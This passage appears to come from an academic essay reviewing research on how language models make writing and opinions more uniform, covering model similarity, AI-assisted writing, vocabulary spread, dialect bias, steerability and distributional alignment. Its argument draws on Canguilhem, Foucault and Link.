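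Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models favor one answer over others that people like equally well, which could teach a language model to drop the others. That is plausible, but the scores' weaker correlation with human ratings in close cases is partly due to the narrow range of those ratings. A judge whose scores are typically off by half a point can still rank answers well if their true ratings run from 1 to 5, but will rank them almost at random if the true ratings all lie between 3.4 and 3.6. The weaker correlation therefore doesn't show that models judge close cases worse than clear ones.

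Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement, much as pooling raters' comparisons does. An answer that half the raters score 1 and the other half score 5 has the same average as one that every rater scores 3.

### How models can agree and still be recognizable

Models from different companies are still easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. The method worked nearly as well on four smaller open assistants, even when the prompts asked for plain text or for no more than 100 words.

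Much of the difference between models lies in word choice, since shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. Word choice doesn't explain all of it, because the classifier still identified the source more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, and did much better than chance on summaries of them.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe names such as Elara and Elias as recurring in fiction written by models from several companies. Each model also has its own profile of favorite names, and Elara is especially typical of Google's Gemma. These profiles differ between languages, but they stay the same when a model reasons before it writes.

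Both findings can be true because a similarity score measures how much two answers have in common overall, while a classifier can use any consistent difference, however small. Suppose model A shows each of 100 small habits, such as opening with "Certainly", in 60% of its answers, and model B shows each in 40%, with all the habits independent. A single habit identifies the right model only 60% of the time. Counting 20 habits raises this to about 81%, and counting all 100 raises it to about 98%, even if the two models give the same advice in every answer.

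Another test by Jiang and colleagues points to the same mixture. For each query, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 from 25 models and found that these came from about eight models on average. The average would be one if the models had nothing in common and, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate, about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

Post-training may even make companies' models easier to recognize. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the model correctly 96.3% of the time for the four open assistants and 87.3% for their base models. The two groups answered different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that preference training moved each family of models toward its own style.

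For the argument about norms, which features the models share matters more than how many. Newspapers with very different house styles, for example, can all support the same war. Critics have most reason to worry about models from different companies taking the same side on disputed questions, and neither embedding similarity nor a classifier's accuracy measures that.

### Writing with a model at hand

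Similar models could affect people by supplying part of what they write. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, ran the experiment most relevant to post-training, because they gave writers both a base model and one tuned on human feedback. They hired 38 experienced writers to write opinion essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, the base model, and one with InstructGPT, the tuned model, each on a different topic. Both models offered five ways to continue whenever the writer asked.

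Writers accepted suggestions from GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally often, and each model supplied around a third of the text in the essays it was used for. But only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. When the researchers reduced each essay to its main points, the average overlap between essays on a topic was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The share of distinct points across all the essays also fell, by one measure from 94% to 88%.

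The extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed. Its five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, while the words and arguments people added themselves were about as varied as before. This is good evidence that a post-trained model's loss of variety carries over into documents people write with its help, but not that the writers had begun to think alike. It also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

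Ideas from a model can have a similar effect on fiction. In a 2024 experiment that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that people with access to such ideas wrote stories that were rated more creative but were more alike. Each writer had a reason to accept the help, even though the collection became less varied.

AI suggestions may change some people's writing more than others', depending on whose writing the model's output already resembles. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity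 between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

The suggestions were slanted. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Most people ignored these and wrote about what they liked, but their descriptions changed. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another with suggestions described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth".

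To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with the model's suggestions to unaided essays from the other country. Indian essays moved toward unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, while American essays moved toward unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Part of the gap may arise because the model's text made up 53% of Indian participants' essays, compared with 42% of Americans'. The statistical tests treat thousands of essay pairs as independent although they come from only 118 people, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

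The requests for leave are the most striking case because they give little reason to mention Diwali or biryani. A classifier could tell Indian from American requests 83% of the time without suggestions but only 60% with them. Always guessing India would have been right 55% of the time.

### Changed opinions and shared edits

*Artificial Hivemind* describes likeness between models' answers, but the same tendency can appear when several models edit a person's work. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

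The students made small revisions in various directions, while the models made larger ones that shifted the essays in much the same direction, whichever company had made the model. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change the argument. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the reverse.

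The edited essays ended up in a part of the embedding space that contained no human essays. If that is right, the models were not pulling them toward an average student's essay. But the claim rests partly on a two-dimensional plot, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such plots captured only 25–41% of the variation in their own data.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. Neutrality is closer to what critics mean by a norm than a preference for certain adjectives is, because it affects which conclusions people endorse. But the researchers randomly assigned only access to the model. Participants chose how much of the essay to have it write, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it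 more.

### When AI use does not make texts more alike

Access to a model does not always make people's writing more alike. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They allowed some students, chosen at random, to use any AI tool, and about 70% of these did. In the group allowed to use AI, a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the text as AI-generated and graders gave the essays higher marks, but the essays were no more alike than those of students without AI.

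The way Contractor and Reyes's students used ChatGPT may explain the difference. They most often asked it to explain a concept, and only 29% of those with access asked it to draft text. Padmakumar and He's writers, by contrast, had to request suggestions for every essay. All of Contractor and Reyes's students also received a short introduction to their topic, which probably made their essays fairly similar to begin with.

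The result can also depend on what researchers measure. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. The literal wording of the code had become more alike, but Burtch found no sign that contestants were converging on the same approaches. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports a similar finding by Sourati and colleagues, who studied 880,000 texts and found that the writing became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

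AI assistance can even make ideas more varied. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions and found that AI assistance improved quality and made some structural features more uniform, but increased the variation in how many perspectives the essays considered. Depth of argument became less varied with one prompt but more varied when the same model was given a more specific one. The study did not observe students in conversation with a model, so it is better evidence of what assistance can do than of what it usually does.

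### What remains when the model is gone

Testing whether a model has a lasting influence on people requires looking at what they later produce without its help. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. These students' advantage in creativity had disappeared when they worked without ChatGPT on the seventh day and again after 30 days, but their ideas remained more alike than those of the control group.

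Contractor and Reyes found less lasting effect. When their students wrote about the same topic a week later without AI, the detector could no longer identify those who had used AI before. Repeated use in creative work may have a more lasting effect than a single study session, but 61 students are too few to settle the question.

The evidence for lasting change is better for single words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had GPT models edit older human texts to find which words the models favored, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They then searched for these words in a podcast data set, since extended to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted, because a host who reads from notes may be reading a model's words.

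Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the records of other words that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favored most, 28 became more common. The rise began with ChatGPT's release, so a general drift in vocabulary is an unlikely explanation.

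An experiment with 496 people showed that conversation with a chatbot can produce such a change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% of participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary. Because the delay was so short, the podcasts are the only evidence here of change over months.

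Neither result shows that people's language became less varied overall. The words that ChatGPT favored spread, but Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words it avoided. A speaker who adds "meticulous" to their vocabulary has more words to choose from. Homogenization would require the new words to displace others or speakers to become harder to tell apart, and the podcast study established neither.

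### Classifications that change people

The later history of "delve" resembles what Hacking, in the 1990s, called a looping effect. When institutions classify people, the people may change in response, and the classification then has to change to fit them. For example, if a school labels some pupils gifted, and the label makes them more confident and they behave differently, the school's idea of a gifted pupil will change too.

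Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that Hacking's loop begins with sorting people into kinds, whereas a language model puts new phrases into circulation. The spread of "delve" did not fit the loop, because nobody had classified the speakers.

The decline of "delve" fits better. After newspapers and social media identified the word as a sign of AI, anyone who said it risked being taken for someone who lets a chatbot write for them. By the last months of the podcast data, the word was 15% less common in science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted, and 35% less common in a general sample. If speakers avoid a word to escape a label, the word becomes a less reliable sign of who deserves the label, which completes Hacking's loop.

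Yakura and colleagues consider avoidance a plausible explanation but note that OpenAI's newer models also stopped favoring the word. That change could easily explain why its use returned to the earlier level. It explains less well why its use fell below that level, since other words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and are still more common than before.

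### The argument about standard language

Sociolinguists have long studied how one way of speaking comes to count as correct. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) applies their work to language models. Standard language ideology is a "bias toward an abstracted, idealized, and homogeneous spoken language", which leads people to regard some varieties as better than others. Linguists consider all varieties equally capable of expression. Smith and colleagues add that no real community speaks the standard, so it is a prescriptive norm that people often mistake for ordinary speech.

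The example resembles Canguilhem's account of the French grammarians, who made the usage of a few Parisians correct for everyone. In the United States, the favored variety reflects the speech of middle-class white men. This standard is more than a common habit because people who depart from it are penalized. Landlords have turned away callers who "sounded Black", and people who speak closer to the standard find it easier to get an education or a job.

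Smith and colleagues describe a study in which users wrote to language models in eight less favored varieties of English. The replies contained at least 84% fewer features of the user's variety, and at least 96% fewer for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English. Native speakers also judged the replies more condescending than replies to standard English.

The missing features alone are weak evidence of ideology, since a person from Ohio would probably also answer a Jamaican in American English. Copying the user would not necessarily be better. In other research that Smith and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English. They may have disliked a clumsy imitation or absorbed the idea that their own variety is out of place. The condescension is stronger evidence because it concerns how the models treat people who don't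 use the standard variety.

There is some evidence that academic authors are moving toward one form of English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages were weaker in research abstracts written after language models arrived, and weaker still when one model rewrote the abstracts. The rewriting test exaggerates the effect in practice, since many authors use no model or use one for only a few sentences. Researchers whom reviewers used to mark down for non-native English may welcome the loss of those traces.

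### A loop from statistics to norms and back

Liapis and Panagopoulos combine these processes in a proposal they call recursive semantic normalization. A model learns regularities from human text and generates new phrases from them. People and institutions select some of these phrases and keep reusing them. Once enough people rely on a phrase and correct those who depart from it, the statistical regularity has become a prescriptive norm. Later models may then learn from the resulting text, but the social part of the loop can continue without retraining.

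Plenty of model-assisted text already exists to feed such a loop. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that language models were used on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and on about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by the end of that year. But they present their account as conceptual, and stress that researchers would have to separate changes due to models from changes that would have happened anyway.

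The evidence covers some links in the loop much better than others.

| Link | Best evidence | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Different models offer similar phrases and ideas | Jiang and colleagues, as corrected by Schaeffer and colleagues | how similar people's own answers would be |
| People put them into their texts | Padmakumar and He; Agarwal and colleagues | how much variety a whole field or country loses |
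| People go on using them unaided | Yakura and colleagues, for single words | opinions and ways of reasoning over several years |
| People hold others to them | only indirect evidence | whether teachers, editors or employers penalize departures |
| The resulting human text changes later models | Sun and colleagues, for training directly on model text | the effect of text that people wrote under a model's influence |

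The habit of using a model's phrases would become a norm if people held others to them, but this is the least studied step. The limited evidence is mixed. Listeners who think less of someone for saying "delve" are enforcing a standard against the model's style, so people can adopt a model's words without approving of them.

Peer review is a closer example of a model's standard affecting people. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. An earlier analysis had found that language models wrote or heavily edited 21% of them. Those reviews gave less weight to the clarity and significance of the research, and more to whether others could reproduce it or apply it at a larger scale. Their scores were also a point higher on average.

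In peer review, a model can influence who gets published even if no reader picks up its vocabulary. The comparison doesn't show that a model caused any paper to be accepted or rejected, and reviewers who rely on a model may differ in other ways from those who don't. A better test would give the same papers to reviewers with and without a model, then check whether authors change their next papers to suit the criteria the reviewers applied.

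## Whether more varied models would normalize less

If similar assistants can pass a standard on to their users, an obvious remedy is to make the assistants' answers more varied. Whether this would satisfy critics depends on which of the three views is right and on what kind of variety a developer restores.

A varied model may give different answers to the same neutral request, or it may have one usual answer and give others when someone asks for them.

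### A narrow default and a lost ability

Dierking and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recipe. An assistant that knows nothing about a user may suggest a dish with animal products every time. If it switches to a vegan dish when it learns that the user is vegan, its default is narrow but it can still be steered; otherwise, it has lost a useful ability. Sixteen answers to a neutral prompt would not show which is the case.

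To see whether post-training can damage the ability as well as narrow the default, the researchers trained models to favor one side in disagreements about values. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures, including individualism against collectivism. The researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side of each dimension, twelve in all. They then tested the copies on new questions, including questions on two topics, work and family, that they had left out of training.

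The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. In each case the model's default shifted toward the trained side and its steerability fell. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The last two rows count a question only if the model got both sides right.

| Share of new questions on which the model | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
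|---|---|---|---|
| chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| recognizes which action fits either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The instruction to take a side was about as forceful as possible, since it told the model that any inconsistent answer was wrong, but the trained models still nearly always chose the side they had learned. To find out whether the models were unable to comply or were refusing to, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked which of the two actions matched it. The models usually failed this test on the same questions where they had failed to follow the instruction, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss.

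The researchers then trained the narrowed models only on such recognition questions. Afterward, the models could follow both sides again and mostly kept their defaults (last column). This is good evidence that a developer can repair steerability without making the default more varied. It is weaker evidence that the lost ability was recognition, because the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so practice on one may help with the other.

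A second experiment used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. This is another reason for doubt, since the two abilities evidently do not always decline together.

The loss was also much smaller when the models wrote in their own words. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, scores for answers arguing against the trained side fell from about 6.3 to 5.1. A model that almost always picked the wrong option could still argue for the requested side. All the training used multiple-choice questions, so part of the collapse in the table may be specific to that format.

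The DPO runs give the clearest evidence that a model's default can narrow while the model remains steerable. Their defaults became almost completely one-sided at every penalty strength, but steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 (in the notation used here) and fell below 25% with β at 0.05. Measuring only the defaults would have missed this difference.

Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided to isolate its effect, and do not claim that the results describe deployed assistants, whose training combines many aims. The best evidence on released models comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which compared three base models with the assistants built on them. The tasks required adapting to examples, such as predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. The assistants were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate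 in only 7.

Many of these losses are small. Google's Gemma 3 correctly predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey 42.1% of the time as a base model and 40.4% as an assistant. The assistants' probability estimates worsened much more than their accuracy because they assigned too much probability to one answer. Released models thus seem to have lost some steerability, but far less than the fall from 88% to 0.9%.

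### Describing views without expressing them

A model may also be able to describe a range of views that its answers do not show. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different respondents, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. To match the real survey, 46% of the pooled answers would have had to change to another option. When they instead asked GPT-4o once for the percentage choosing each option, the figure was 22%. The second prompt works the same way as Verbalized Sampling.

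GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the respondent-question pairs that were repeated. Such consistency would be fine in one person with a settled opinion, but six demographic facts fit many people who disagree with one another. A model that gives one answer for all of them represents the group as a single type.

In simpler tests, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 attempts, yet described the split correctly. This shows that GPT-4o failed to sample as instructed, but it shows little about the model's knowledge, because the prompt had already stated the split. The survey result is more informative about that knowledge, since GPT-4o had to supply the percentages itself.

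The failure seems to grow during post-training. An OLMo 2 base model was already an unreliable sampler, with an average error of 24% on a set of stated distributions. The error rose to 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

These findings count against any critic who thinks that training erases alternatives from a model. Much of the information survives, and a better prompt can recover it. But someone who wants to hear the case for a view, rather than learn that 4% of Americans hold it, would still need a steerable model.

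### Training toward a chosen mix of views

A developer who wants the default itself to be more varied has to decide how varied. Dierking and colleagues' method turns that decision into a target mix of perspectives, with a penalty for departing from it. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of answers that would express perspective *s* under the usual objective, and *q*(*s*) its target share. For a single prompt, the best compromise gives each perspective a share proportional to

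*p*(*s*)^(1 − *w*) × *q*(*s*)^*w*,

where *w* runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the usual objective would make an assistant recommend closing the main street 98% of the time, and the target is an even split. The odds of 49 to 1 become 7 to 1 when *w* is one half, so the assistant recommends closure about 88% of the time. When *w* is 0.9, it does so about 60% of the time.

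Dierking and colleagues also prove that the correction leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each perspective unchanged. If nearly every answer in favor of closure used the argument about pedestrians' safety before the correction, nearly every such answer will still use it. Similarly, a nurse in either kind of story could still be called Sarah. The method therefore restores variety in stance but not in reasons or wording.

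The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen dimension and to rate each answer's stance from 1 to 7. It pools the ratings across all these prompts before comparing them with the target, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many samples. A model can therefore meet the target by always supporting the closure of the main street and always opposing higher parking charges. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, since users rarely need an assistant to take a different stance when they repeat a question. However, this variation across topics doesn't help a resident who disagrees with the model about the main street.

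They tried the method in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In one, the reward model favored competitive achievement, while the target concerned attitudes to authority. The share of answers favoring achievement rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target for authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence fell only to 0.67, from 1.12. Reward and variety can thus coexist to some extent, but only on dimensions where the developer has set a target for variety, since answers on achievement, which had no target, collapsed toward one view as usual.

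Neither target gave any weight to the neutral position, and the improvement in the second run came mainly from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%. The method also scored refusals and generic replies below any answer that took a recognizable stance. These were choices for a demonstration, and another developer could reverse them, but they show that a target for variety also defines which answers are unwanted.

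Other methods take the target from people. Sorensen and colleagues train base models on more than 40 sources of varied data, including individuals' opinions, to teach them to cover a range of answers and adapt to examples. On unfamiliar multiple-choice tasks, their models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2, so the method mostly avoids the loss that ordinary post-training causes. A developer would still have to combine it with other training to teach the model to hold a conversation.

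Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama assistant directly on the distributions of answers to political survey questions. The average distance from the human distribution, which accounts for how far apart the options are, fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions. Choosing the best single sampling temperature instead reduced it only to 0.17. A higher temperature spreads the answers out but cannot change their ranking, so if a model ranks an unpopular option first, no temperature will make it match the survey. Jo also trained the assistant on answers from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what people said in a survey, and it lost some of its creative ability.

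A model can also respond to an instruction without representing anyone better. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a check for this:

Δ = *D*(default, group) − *D*(steered, group),

where *D* is the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the group's. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and the model supports it 40% of the time by default but 100% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. If *D* is the difference between the percentages, it was 20 points and is now 40, so Δ is −20. The model was easy to steer, and steering turned the group into a caricature.

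A model that matched a survey perfectly would still reflect the choices of whoever wrote the survey. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model with these proportions would represent the respondents better than one that always recommended a higher minimum wage. But the survey has no option for people who think the government should leave inequality alone or who want public ownership of industry. Someone also has to decide whether the relevant population is one country's adults or all of the assistant's users. Jo notes that the target may be an ideal such as fairness rather than a population's answers, and Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of targets to future work.

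### When variety is itself the norm

If normalization means concentration around a statistical norm, a model trained toward a wider mix of views normalizes less. Critics who complain that the majority's answer has displaced the others should accept this as an improvement. Mader's own argument is harder to answer, because it is about placing unlike things on one scale, and stance-distribution matching adds a seven-point scale to the one the reward model already applies.

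Foucault's 1978 lectures support a reading on which a managed range of variation can itself be a form of normalization. The two kinds of target correspond fairly well to his two procedures. Training toward a mix that the developer specifies in advance is normation, because the mix is a prescribed model, though it prescribes a whole distribution rather than one best answer. A mix taken from a survey derives the norm from observed figures, as the smallpox officials did. Dierking and colleagues' theory also includes a tolerance for how far the answers may stray from the target, much like the band of acceptable theft in Foucault's example.

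The German literary scholar Jürgen Link describes this kind of normality in more detail in Mihan, Haakenson and Link's interview *Standard Deviation* (2004), where he distinguishes two forms of "normalism". "Protonormalism", which appeared in the nineteenth century, sets a narrow normal range with strict limits. "Flexible normalism", which became established in Western societies in the 1960s, widens the range and tolerates a good deal of variety within it. In this second form, averages guide people without binding them. People learn where they stand in a distribution and adjust themselves, and they feel safe as long as they are far from its limits. An assistant that answered a disputed question with the percentage of people holding each view would be providing this kind of guidance.

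However wide the range is, it has limits. Link, in an essay in Uecker and Göttsche's collection *Norms, Normality and Normalization* (2014), argues that no mathematical criterion determines where they lie, so a culture has to justify them in other ways. Kelle (2013), in *Normierung und Normalisierung der Kindheit*, a study of norms in childhood, gives the example of developmental charts. Most class up to 95% of children as normal, which leaves room for children to differ. But the threshold still turns a gradual scale into a yes-or-no judgment that professionals use to decide which children need help.

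Link's example of homosexuality shows what people gain and lose when the limits of the normal move. Protonormalism counted only heterosexual, procreative sex as normal. Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behavior helped widen the range, and gay men and lesbians gained a place in it. In Link's view, they entered it as separate individuals, each at some point in the distribution, although their movement had begun by criticizing the whole idea of normality. Something similar may happen to a dissenting opinion that appears in a tenth of an assistant's answers. More people will hear it, but as one position on a scale that its supporters did not choose and might reject.

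Link treats flexible normalism as less restrictive than the strict kind, calling it "something entirely different", and he is surely right that moving from outside the limits to inside them can matter a great deal to people. Critics who use his theory therefore can't dismiss a more varied assistant as essentially the same as the old one. They can reasonably ask where its limits are, who set them, and what happens to answers outside them. But calling it flexible normalism does not show that the limits are wrong, since almost everybody wants an assistant to have some.

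### Steerability and the capacity to set norms

Canguilhem's idea of health looks like a better standard than variety, because it concerns what a living being could do if its conditions changed. Steerability is also a capacity that ordinary behavior may not reveal. The person with a weak heart in the ground-floor flat had an orderly year, and only a change of conditions would show how little they could cope with. Similarly, two of the DPO-trained models had almost equally one-sided defaults, and only instructing them to take the other side showed which one still could.

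Canguilhem ranks norms by how much they allow, and this ranking also applies here to some extent. By that test, the models are generally better after recognition training than before it, because they mostly keep their defaults and can also take the opposing side.

But the comparison fails on the point that mattered most to Canguilhem, which is that a healthy being can set new norms for itself. A steerable model follows a norm that somebody else has put in the prompt. In Dierking and colleagues' tests, a model succeeded by following the stated principle, whatever it would otherwise have recommended. A model that always succeeded would be less like a healthy organism than like the docile pupil that the École Militaire wanted. Dierking and colleagues regard steerability as necessary but not sufficient for alignment, because an assistant usually has to work out which principle applies. Even an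 assistant that did this well would be choosing among principles, not creating one because its own life required it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that one answer is better or worse *for the model* than another, in the way that food or warmth is good for an animal.

Canguilhem's idea applies better to the people who use the assistant. They are living beings with their own norms, and a steerable assistant may help them live and work by those norms, while one that always returns to its default may hinder them. Giuseppe Bianco, in a chapter on normativity, describes "power-conferring norms", which give someone the power to create other norms. A developer's rule that users may set an assistant's perspective is somewhat like this. It gives users real power to set norms, but the developer decides how far that power extends and can take it back.

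### The case for narrow defaults

A defender of current practice can reply that a good assistant needs narrow defaults. Someone who asks which number to call in an emergency wants the right one every time. Even when several answers are reasonable, an assistant that knows nothing about the user still has to recommend something, and changing the recommendation each time would help nobody. On this view, developers should keep models steerable and widen the default only for a particular reason.

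I find this reply convincing for facts, safety and many matters of convenience. It also fits Dierking and colleagues' results, which show that a model can keep a narrow default and still follow other views. It is less convincing for disputed questions, because being able to override a default helps only users who know there is an alternative. A vegan knows to ask for a different recipe. But in the case Kouros's argument suggests, someone who asks why they are out of work may never have considered causes outside their CV. If the assistant offers only CV tips, it won't help that person that it can also discuss the local economy on request.

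An assistant could keep a consistent default and mention the main alternatives in the same answer, so that users know what else they might ask for. Somebody would still have to decide which alternatives to mention. Overridable defaults also burden users unevenly, because only people whose views differ from the default have to explain them, and they have to do so again whenever the assistant has no record of what they said before.
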